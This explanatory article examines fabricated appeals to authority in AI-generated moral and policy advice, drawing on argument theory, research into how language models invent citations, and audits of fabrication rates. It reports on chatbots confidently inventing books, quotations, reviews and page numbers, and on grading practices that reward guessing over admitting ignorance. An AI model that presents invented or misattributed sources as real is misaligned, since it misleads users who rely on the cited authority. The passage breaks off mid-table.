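# Fabricated appeals to authority in AI moral and policy advice

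## What an appeal to authority is and how it can be false

An appeal to authority backs a claim by saying that an expert, text, study or institution supports it. A patient who takes a tablet because a doctor recommends it relies on one, and so does a columnist who quotes Kant against lying. AI models also make such appeals. When people ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT whether they should report a colleague, or how a city should treat rough sleepers, the reply may cite a philosopher, a study, a verse of scripture or a court case. The claims these sources are cited to support, about what someone ought to do or what a policy ought to be, are called normative claims. In some replies, the source does not exist, never said what the reply attributes to it, or does not support the point.

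No study appears to directly count invented authorities in moral advice or isolate their effect on moral opinion. The evidence comes from related cases, such as invented references in academic writing and invented precedents in court filings. The tools for judging an appeal to authority come from an older literature on argument, whose writers had human speakers in mind.

The chatbots run on language models, which learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Shao (2025) stresses in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that they do this without any intent to deceive. In recall from training, a model produces a source from these patterns without looking anything up. In retrieval, the system first searches the web or a database and then writes its answer from what it finds. Retrieval can make answers more accurate, according to Shao,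 but errors persist.

### When citing an authority is good reasoning

Logic textbooks long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Its Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam* (*verecundia* means modesty), goes back to John Locke, who complained that people cite a great name to make anyone who disagrees look insolent. But nobody can check everything personally, and Hinton (2021), in *On Appeals to Non-existent Authorities as Arguments from Analogy*, observes that education, medicine and the division of labour all depend on taking some people's word. Most theorists of argument now regard the appeal as reasonable but defeasible, meaning it holds for now but may fail when new information arrives.

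The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton worked out the best-known account, at length in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, a book of 1997, and again in *On a Razor's Edge* (2014). Walton's scheme has two premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in some domain, and the proposition A belongs to that domain.
- E asserts A.
- So, presumably, A is true.

Six critical questions go with the scheme:

1. *Expertise:* how credible is E as an expert?
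2. *Field:* does A fall within E's own field?
3. *Opinion:* what did E actually say, and does it imply A?
4. *Trustworthiness:* is E honest, careful and free of bias?
5. *Consistency:* do other experts agree?
6. *Backup evidence:* what does E base the assertion on?

If someone raises one of these questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument lapses, but each good answer strengthens it. Who must provide evidence depends on the question. In Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton uses, a person who cites an expert must supply the backup evidence on request. A doubter who says that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, must also offer some evidence. This division suits a courtroom, where both sides can call witnesses, better than it suits a lone reader of a chatbot's answer, who may not know the field well enough to show that its experts disagree.

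Walton also borrows the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between a rebutter, which is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutter, which is a reason to think the evidence given for a claim doesn't support it. If an object looks red and I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, I have lost my reason for calling it red, though it may still be red. Discovering that a source is fake is an undercutter, because it leaves the reader with one reason fewer to believe the advice, though the advice may still be good.

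The philosopher Moti Mizrahi disputes that expert opinion deserves even this provisional credit. He argued in 2013 that an expert's say-so gives a claim weak support or none, and cited evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the barest form of the argument, with a single premise, and that this form goes wrong because it leaves out the critical questions. Walton is right about the form of the argument, but his reply doesn't answer the evidence about experts' accuracy. Where the experts in a field really do little better than chance, an appeal that passes every other critical question should still fail the last one, about evidence.

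The critical questions are also hard to ask. Walton describes a halo effect around experts, which makes laypeople feel presumptuous for doubting them. A chatbot can have this effect too, as well as the sources it cites. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) attributes the models' impression of professional authority to their fluency. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) tests whether 11 language models can themselves come up with useful critical questions about a given argument, including arguments from expert opinion.

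### What changes when the question is a moral one

Walton's scheme fits claims of fact best. Suppose a private university must decide whether to cancel a talk by a speaker whose views many of its students find hateful. A study could help with the factual part of that question. It might show, for example, whether speakers gain a larger audience when a university cancels them. But it could not show how the university should weigh that effect against its students' distress, so citing it as authority for the decision itself would overstate what it supports.

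The authority of statutes and scriptures rests on a right to direct people rather than on knowledge. Walton and Koszowy (2014), in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, separate epistemic authority, which belongs to people who know a field, from deontic authority, which belongs to people or bodies entitled to direct others. A doctor has epistemic authority when recommending a drug and exercises deontic authority when revoking an elderly patient's driving licence. Walton and Koszowy propose separate questions for deontic authority: whether the person comes under the institution at all, whether its directive applies to their circumstances, whether the interpretation is correct, and whether the supposed authority really holds that position.

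A statute that passes these tests can settle what the law requires, but not whether the law is just. Hinton gives the example of *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the US Supreme Court reasoned from the supposed intentions of the Constitution's framers that Scott, as a man of African descent, was not a citizen. The judgment determined Scott's legal status but did not make it just. The authority of scripture depends on whether people accept it. Hinton notes that appeals to religious figures are likely to be strong only for people already committed to their authority, and says the same of appeals to Yoda among *Star Wars* fans.

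Philosophers have no official power to bind anyone, so naming one adds weight to a moral claim only if some people have moral expertise, as geologists have expertise about rock, or if the philosopher's argument comes with the name. Philosophers dispute whether such expertise exists and whether moral deference (accepting a moral judgment because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it) is ever a good idea. A wrong name does limited damage when the reply includes the argument, because the reader can weigh it, but a reader given only the name has nothing else to go on.

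Walton and Koszowy suspect that many bad appeals to authority rely on confusing the two kinds of authority, so that an expert's opinion is presented as an order and therefore not open to question. This confusion comes easily in moral advice, where "Kant forbids it" sounds like a law even though Kant could only offer reasons.

### Six kinds of false authority

An appeal to authority can be false in at least six ways. The table gives an example of each, using the university's question. In every example the answer is no, the talk should go ahead.

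| Kind | Definition | The answer, with its false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A person, work, study, case or web address that never existed | "No. The ethicist Helena Varnholt proves in *The Duty to Hear* (2011) that cancelling would be wrong." *Varnholt and the book are made up for this example.* |
| Garbled source | A real work with wrong details, such as the wrong author, year or journal | "No. James Mill explains why in *On Liberty* (1869)." *The author was his son, John Stuart Mill, and the year was 1859.* |
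| Misattribution | Words or a view assigned to someone who did not say or hold them | "No. Voltaire said that he would defend to the death the right to say things he disapproved of." *The line is by Evelyn Beatrice Hall.* |
| Unsupporting source | A real, correctly named source that does not back the claim | "No. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a private university to cancel." *The amendment restrains government, and a private university is not part of it.* |
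| Unnamed authority | A phrase with nothing in it that anyone can check | "No. Ethicists agree that the talk should go ahead." |
| Inflated authority | A real source with overstated standing, such as one disputed view presented as a consensus | "No. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) settled the matter, and philosophers accept its answer." *The book does defend free discussion, but philosophers still argue about its limits.* |

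**Invented sources** make most of Walton's questions unanswerable. Hinton reached this conclusion about a related but respectable appeal, to the "historian of the future" who will supposedly judge today's politicians. All six questions concern the expert or the expert's peers, and in Hinton's case none of these people exists. Helena Varnholt is invented too, but real ethicists exist, so a reader can still ask what they think. Their answer would test the claim, but Varnholt would still add no support to it. The wording doesn't reveal that she is invented, so a reader needs an existence check, meaning a search for whether the source exists as described. For a book, that takes a library catalogue and a few minutes.

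**Garbled sources** are the mildest of the six. The wrong details make it harder to check what the author said, but once the reader finds the right work, every one of Walton's questions may have a good answer. The same catalogue search catches the error, but the reader may stop there. A search for an 1869 book by James Mill finds nothing, just as a search for Varnholt does, and a hurried reader could conclude that *On Liberty* is invented too.

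**Misattribution** makes an appeal to authority fail the opinion question, though it can still pass the others. Voltaire is a strong authority to cite on free expression, but the famous line "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ..." comes from Hall (1906), *The Friends of Voltaire*, which used it to describe his reaction to the burning of another writer's book. The quotation site WIST (2016) reproduces the passage, in which the sentence ends with "was his attitude now". Hall later explained that the words were her own and should not have been in quotation marks. More than a century after the book appeared, Facebook users were still sharing the line as Voltaire's. Sylvester (2019), in *Did Voltaire Say, ‘I May Disapprove Of What You Say’*, rated the attribution false but acknowledged that the sentiment may well reflect Voltaire's beliefs.

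A defender could use that concession to argue that Voltaire *would* have said it. Hinton treats this as a separate argument, an analogy from what the dead person did say, and it needs its own evidence. Readers can't easily catch a misattribution without help, because a quotation with no page or title could be anywhere in the author's works. It took a specialist to rule that out for Voltaire. Shapiro (2006), the editor of the *Yale Dictionary of Quotations*, reported in *Voltaire's quote?* that the line appears nowhere in Voltaire's writings.

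*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) says that language models echo ideas that are "sufficiently popular in their training data", so they may be especially likely to repeat popular errors when they recall from training. The Voltaire line is such a well-known misattribution that its correction is popular too, but obscure misattributions have no popular correction to offset them.

**Unsupporting sources** fail the other half of the opinion question because what they say does not imply the claim. The First Amendment also fails Walton and Koszowy's question about who comes under an authority. An existence check does not catch unsupporting sources. The reader needs a support check, which means reading the source to see whether it implies the claim. This is easy for a short text that anyone can read but much harder for a long book or a paywalled study, and professionals also make mistakes. *Bartlett's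 Familiar Quotations* traced the Voltaire line to a letter of 6 February 1770. The letter exists but does not contain the line, an error Shapiro attributes to a misreading of another dictionary of quotations.

**Unnamed authorities** are the only kind that a reader can catch from the wording alone. When no expert is named, nobody can ask about the expert's expertise, field, honesty or evidence, and "ethicists agree" presupposes that the claim is consistent with what other experts say. Walton counts the failure to name the expert among the most common faults of everyday appeals to expert opinion. Hinton puts "some scientists say" in the same group as a Great Aunt Nelly produced for the occasion. The phrase may still be true, but it gives no support as it stands, and the reader cannot tell from it whether support exists.

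**Inflated authority** fails the consistency question, and often the expertise question too. It is the hardest kind for an outsider to detect. A citation of *On Liberty* names a real book with the right author and date, and the book does defend free discussion, so it passes an existence check and may pass a quick support check. Only someone who knows the later literature will notice that the word "settled" is false. Retrieval doesn't reliably prevent this, because a model can find a real page and still present it as more authoritative than it is. Shao opens with an incident from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which places a machine-written summary above search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

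A single conversation can contain several of these kinds. In March 2023 the philosopher Daniel Little questioned a version of ChatGPT that could not search the web about two of his own books. *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (Little, 2023) reports that it supplied five quotations from *Confronting Evil in History*, with page numbers. None of them is in the book, and one was attributed to page 97 of a 68-page book. Asked for reviews of the other book, ChatGPT produced three, each with praise in quotation marks, and credited them to well-respected scholars in real and suitable journals. When Little objected that the reviews did not exist, it apologised and suggested that he look for reviews on JSTOR, Project MUSE or Google Scholar. The quotations were misattributions, and the reviews were invented sources with real names attached. Little could spot the fabrications because he had written the books.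 His report covers one user and an early system, and his questions were about the contents of books rather than what anyone ought to do.

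## How a language model comes to name a source that does not exist

When a language model recalls a source from training, it writes the citation as it writes everything else, one likely piece at a time, with no catalogue to consult. Asked whether the private university should cancel a talk, a model might begin, "No, the talk should go ahead." In essays and court opinions, a source often follows a claim like that, so "as the philosopher" is a likely next phrase. A name has to come next, and many names would fit. The model then adds a title that suits the name and the topic, a publisher that suits the title, and a year that suits the rest. No step checks that the parts belong to one real work.

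Nobody appears to have traced these steps in a moral answer, and their order can differ. Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, so they may name a source before stating a position. When the position comes first, the source was probably not the reason for it.

Academic references show more plainly how a model mixes parts of real works. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. The model gave a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real marketing researchers who have published together, the title starts like that of another team's paper, and the journal the model named is real.

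### Which parts of a citation go wrong

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to suggest five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and to leave a field blank if it was unsure. He checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were garbled, and 17 matched no known paper.

Accuracy depended heavily on how often a paper had been cited, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Among the papers that exist, the correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the accuracy of the model's record was 0.75. The model began to shift from making up records to recalling them at around 90 citations, and its records became near-perfect at 1,248. Niimi describes papers above that level as memorised almost word for word, which is too strong, because the study's own examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

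In the most famous of these cases, the model credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow is the lead author of two well-known papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have written surveys with similar wording. The model seems to have blended them, an effect Niimi calls memory interference. Moral philosophy also has works with similar titles, such as Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* and his later *The Metaphysics of Morals*, so the same error could well occur there.

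Some details are also easier to recall than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right even at fairly low citation counts, but it almost never got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes these differences to people mentioning a paper's title and lead author when they discuss it online, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suspects that the model estimates when research on the topic was most active and picks a year from that period.

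Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, ran a much larger test on nine fairly small models that anyone can download. They asked for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected 108,000 references. A program looked up each one in OpenAlex, an open index of research, and an AI model with web search rechecked the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. The table gives the share of references in which each detail was correct, including the DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication.

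| Detail | Best overall model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), 5 references requested | Same model, 15 requested | Range across all nine models, 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% | 13.1% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Venue (journal or conference) | 39.8% | 38.6% | 12.5–38.6% |
| Title | 45.8% | 40.2% | 10.9–40.2% |
| Year | 43.0% | 40.6% | 21.5–40.6% |
| DOI | 54.9% | 53.5% | 6.4–53.5% |
| All five | 10.5% | 8.0% | 0.4–8.0% |

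Every model got authors' names wrong more often than any other detail. Longer lists were less accurate. Within a list, the first two references were the most reliable, and accuracy fell sharply at the third before levelling off. Chen and colleagues conclude that models use up their most reliable memories early. Citation style made no measurable difference. Extra training on another model's written-out reasoning seemed to reduce accuracy. When asked for 15 references, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got all five details right 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a version with this extra training.

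Niimi found first authors among the easiest details to recall, whereas Chen and colleagues found authors the hardest. Both results may hold, because Niimi scored the first author separately, and a single wrong co-author may make a whole author list wrong.

Moral advice usually names one philosopher and perhaps a book, without co-authors or page numbers, so it relies mostly on the details models recall best. If these findings carry over, a model should usually cite Mill's *On Liberty* correctly and be much less reliable about a living ethicist whose work few people discuss, though neither study tested this.

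### Signs of the error inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for traces of the errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical classifiers, to tell wrong details from correct ones using these numbers alone. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong detail as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the type of detail they had trained on, such as authors, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other types, such as titles. Wrong and correct details were less clearly separated in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

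The model thus contains a usable sign of the error, yet it prints the reference without warning. But the researchers ran the probes on finished references that they had fed back through the model, so the result doesn't show that the model could have flagged an error before writing it.

The researchers then searched for the individual neurons, or small computing units, whose activity best predicted errors. Out of about 1.77 million candidates they kept between 30 and 224 for each type of detail. If these neurons help to cause errors, amplifying them should produce more errors and silencing them should produce fewer. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, and doing the same for the other details lowered their accuracy by between 9 and 21 percentage points. Silencing the neurons had mixed effects:

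- Title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, and author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%.
- DOI accuracy barely changed, from 54.6% to 55.2%.
- Year accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.5%, and venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%.

Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy on all five details, which suggests that the selected neurons have some special role. The evidence is still weak, because each setting called for only 100 references and the gain in titles was only six or seven of them. The advantage over random neurons also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Quadrupling the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero as well, which looks more like general damage to the model than a specific effect on false titles.

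### Why models guess instead of leaving a gap

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model that cannot recall a source names one anyway because of how it learns from text and how developers grade it afterwards. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, none with the right title or year.

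The researchers reject the idea that writing word by word causes these errors, since people also speak one word at a time. Their argument starts with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so the model must have seen it in training. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, the researchers use a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has learned only from text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

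The formal result says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of training examples, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for a birthday). *δ* measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, which is usually small at this stage. With many examples and many possible wrong answers, the corrections shrink and the error rate is at least roughly *s*. The proof relies on the fact that a model whose probabilities cannot separate true statements from false ones will also produce false ones.

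The title and date of an obscure book are close to arbitrary in this sense, and a book that appears in only one reference list is like a birthday that appears in only one obituary. A philosopher's views are less arbitrary, because someone who knows that a writer is a utilitarian can often guess what that writer would say about a dilemma. The theorem therefore applies more directly to invented books than to misattributed opinions.

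It also assumes that the training data contain no errors. An earlier version of the argument, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, didn't use any notion of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version counts any statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from. Attributing the famous line about free speech to Voltaire would then count as a fact, so a theory of guessing isn't needed to explain why a model repeats a popular misattribution.

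Kalai and colleagues argue that a model could always avoid false answers by saying "I don't know", but that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

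They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's confidence is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). An answer given with a confidence of 0.5 then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, while abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of 0.5, and abstaining still scores 0.

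A full citation is a riskier guess than a single fact because several details must all be right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of the author, the title and the year, and that errors in the three are independent. Its confidence in the whole citation should then be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, it could give the title alone but not the full citation.

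Some of the strongest current models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of the same name, with 6,000 factual questions in six fields that an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources. The paper defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The test's overall score also deducts points for wrong guesses. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits the gains of a slightly older Google model partly to fewer hallucinations.

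These rates leave out the questions that a model answers correctly. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong guesses among the other 40. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, so a model can know a lot and still guess often when it doesn't know. But the test asks for facts, and it doesn't measure how often models invent references. A model that declines to guess a fact might still add a doubtful source to its advice.

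### Whether training rewards the look of authority

Right-or-wrong grading fits moral advice poorly because a question such as whether to report a colleague has no answer key. Developers also train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method that can be used for any question. If people prefer answers with citations, this training could teach a model to include them.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For seven weeks in 2025, they ran a public website where users put questions to two unnamed AI systems, both with web search, and could vote for the better answer. From 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, they estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for answer length, where zero would mean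 no relationship.

For about 800 conversations, an AI system read the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims. Voters favoured claims with an irrelevant citation (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as claims with a supporting one (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters may like thorough answers, which tend to have more citations, or they may not open the links. Experiments that vary only the citations give better evidence about trust.

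The link between votes and training is less certain, because Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences reduced false statements, including common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues compared one model before and after its training as an assistant and found almost no difference in the accuracy of its references. But they asked for references each time, so their comparison can't show whether the training makes a model more likely to offer references unasked.

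Three of the ten tests reviewed by Kalai and colleagues use AI models to grade answers, and these graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The scoring guide for one of the tests, WildBench, may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A grader that doesn't look up sources could also give credit for a well-formed fake reference.

This suggests one way invented authorities could enter moral advice. If the people or models rating the advice favor cited support without checking it, naming a philosopher could raise a reply's score even if the philosopher doesn't exist. No study in this group tested this full explanation on moral questions. The closest hint in *Search Arena* is that answers to requests for recommendations averaged 6.9 citations, against 5.7 for simple factual questions, but most recommendations have nothing to do with ethics.

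### Why web search reduces the fault without removing it

With retrieval, a model can copy an author's name and a title from a page instead of reconstructing them from memory. This should prevent many invented and garbled sources, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced false statements. But retrieval helps only if the system runs a search. Miroyan and colleagues list the choice between searching and relying on memory as a problem for future research. A question about a broken promise may not look like one that needs a search, and the model may then name Kant from memory.

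Users may not push developers to search more in such cases. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in an ordinary chat setting, with citations hidden. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. Ties were especially common when people asked for guidance or analysis. When the researchers tested the version without search on the site for search systems, it lost 126 comparisons, won 90 and tied 99.

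A model that searches for a good source may not find one. Kalai and colleagues point out that under ordinary grading, a guess still scores better than admitting failure, so the model still has an incentive to invent a source.

Even after a successful search, the model must still connect the page to the claim. Miroyan and colleagues examined irrelevant citations and found that models had made up connections, cited loosely related pages or drifted from what the source said. A model giving moral advice could find a reliable encyclopedia article on Kant's ethics and cite it for a verdict on workplace gossip that the article never mentions.

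## How often models invent philosophers, books and studies

Nobody appears to have counted the invented sources in AI moral advice, and research on such advice has focused on the verdicts. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) compares different models' recommendations in medical ethics cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for arguing well about moral questions. The model committed to verdicts more readily, but its moral judgment did not improve.

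The closest evidence comes from researchers who ask models for academic references, or collect the web addresses that models cite, and check whether each one exists. These audits measure how often a model's citations are fabricated, but not how often it cites anything in moral advice, which matters just as much. A model that invents half its sources but cites one in only 2% of its replies would give a false source in 1% of them, while a model that invents a tenth of its sources but cites one in every reply would do so in 10%.

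It is unclear how often models cite sources without being asked. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI health information, reports that models often gave no references unless users requested them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) told models not to cite any papers or authors and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. Naser concludes that models never cite papers spontaneously, but the result mostly shows that they followed the instruction.

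### When a user asks for references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from 13 companies for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. They extracted 331,809 references from the replies. A program searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web, and marked the reference as invalid unless it found a real title more than 90% similar.

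Half of the references (50.3%) failed. Failure rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and confirmed 392.

Ordinary advice probably contains a smaller share of invented references, because a model that gives moral advice has no quota to fill. The prompt required an exact number of references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that could produce only six real papers on a topic had to invent four to reach ten. The differences between topics are more informative. The failure rate, averaged over the models, was 28.8% for research on computers and language, 62.2% for "computers and society" (the category that includes computer ethics) and 80.2% for digital libraries.

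Naser's March 2026 audit covered ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, and four fields: structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. The prompts told the models to list at least eight papers but cite only those they were confident existed. Failure rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Requests for recent work had a higher failure rate (74.1%) than requests for the most influential work (55.0%), which fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalled much-cited papers best. Both rates are well above the audit's overall 41.7%, probably because the overall figure includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

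Newer models have not always invented fewer references. According to Naser, a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references on 42 topics from many disciplines, while GPT-4 invented 18%. Naser also found that the rate fell from 45.3% in GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% in GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, covers intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions, and found that a GPT model still invented 27% of its references outright and Grok invented 50%.

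### When the system can search the web

Systems with web search cite far fewer nonexistent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to questions about finance, science and technology. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, but the abstract gives 53,090.

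A program tried to open each address. If the page did not load, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the address had once worked. Without one, Rao and colleagues counted the address as invented. By this test, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The archive is incomplete, so some of these addresses may have been real.

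Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for systems that search and answer directly. Google's agent accounts for most of the difference, since OpenAI's invented only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they had no access to its internal design.

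A second test used questions written by experts in 32 fields and three models with web search (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The figures for each field count all dead links, both invented and expired. The overall rate was 8.2%. Theology had the highest rate, at 11.4%, followed by classical studies at 11.1%, and business had the lowest, at 5.4%. Philosophy and law were not among the ten highest or five lowest fields, so their rates must lie between 6.2% and 8.3%. The theology figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 14.6%) and may partly reflect small websites that have closed.

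A page can also load and still not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems with 500 difficult questions on law, research, medicine and coding, taken from a set of 950. The models under test had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an AI model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every field except coding, an AI judge then looked up a sample of the sources and read them in full where it could. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim.

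On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a nonexistent or garbled source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sources that did not back the claim were much more common, at 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 even with search. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also point out that many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its details usually appear only in the paper itself. The same is true of much moral philosophy. Thousands of pages mention *On Liberty*, but far fewer explain what Mill says about a particular kind of case.

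In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and papers the researchers had invented, and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented works but tended to guess about the obscure ones. A user who asks about a little-known living ethicist may therefore get more false detail than one who asks about an ethicist who doesn't exist.

The systems in these two audits date from 2025 or earlier. No comparable test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

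### When the source is a quotation

Moral advice often quotes famous lines, and models are poor at matching quotations to their authors. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who wrote each of thousands of quotations. Without search, leading models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author about 25% to 27% of the time on one of the study's two sets of quotations.

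The three-quarters failure rate is not an estimate of how often quotations in moral advice have the wrong name attached. It includes replies that named nobody, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in almost all the models that offer it. Accuracy also rose with the author's fame, so a model should do better with Kant than with a minor essayist. Most important, the models were given a quotation and had to name its author, whereas in most advice a model starts with an author such as Kant and then supplies the words. *QUILL* (2024), which is closer to that situation, reports that when models of the time had to supply a famous quotation to suit a passage, the quotation was often not genuine or had the wrong name attached.

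### Why the rates differ so much

Rates of 3% and 95% can both be correct, because the researchers tested different systems on different tasks and counted different things as errors. The topic alone can raise the rate several-fold. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, in which a model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on two less-studied conditions, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The rate also varied by date in the audit by Xu and colleagues, where 27.6% of the references dated 2000 failed, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Many of the 2025 references would have appeared after the models' training ended.

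Evidence on the humanities is scarce and hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues report that Mugaanyi and colleagues (2024) found false DOIs in 89.4% of humanities citations and 29.1% of natural science citations. They also report that 38.3% of the humanities DOIs were valid, but 89.4% false and 38.3% valid can't be shares of the same total. Naser describes the same paper as a study of 3,451 citations that found the highest rates for poorer countries. At least one of these two citation audits probably misdescribes the paper. A citation of a real book can also have a false DOI, so even a rate of 89.4% would not mean that models invent nine out of ten of the humanities works they cite.

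The effect of search also depends on how researchers test it. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, turning on search and step-by-step reasoning slightly raised the average failure rate, from 52.7% to 54.8%. But they reached the models through an outside service, and they acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. Fan and colleagues used the companies' default search settings, so their results are better evidence of the effect of search.

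The definition of an error can matter more than any of these factors. The table compares two ways of counting errors in each of three audits.

| Audit | One way to count | Rate | Another way to count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
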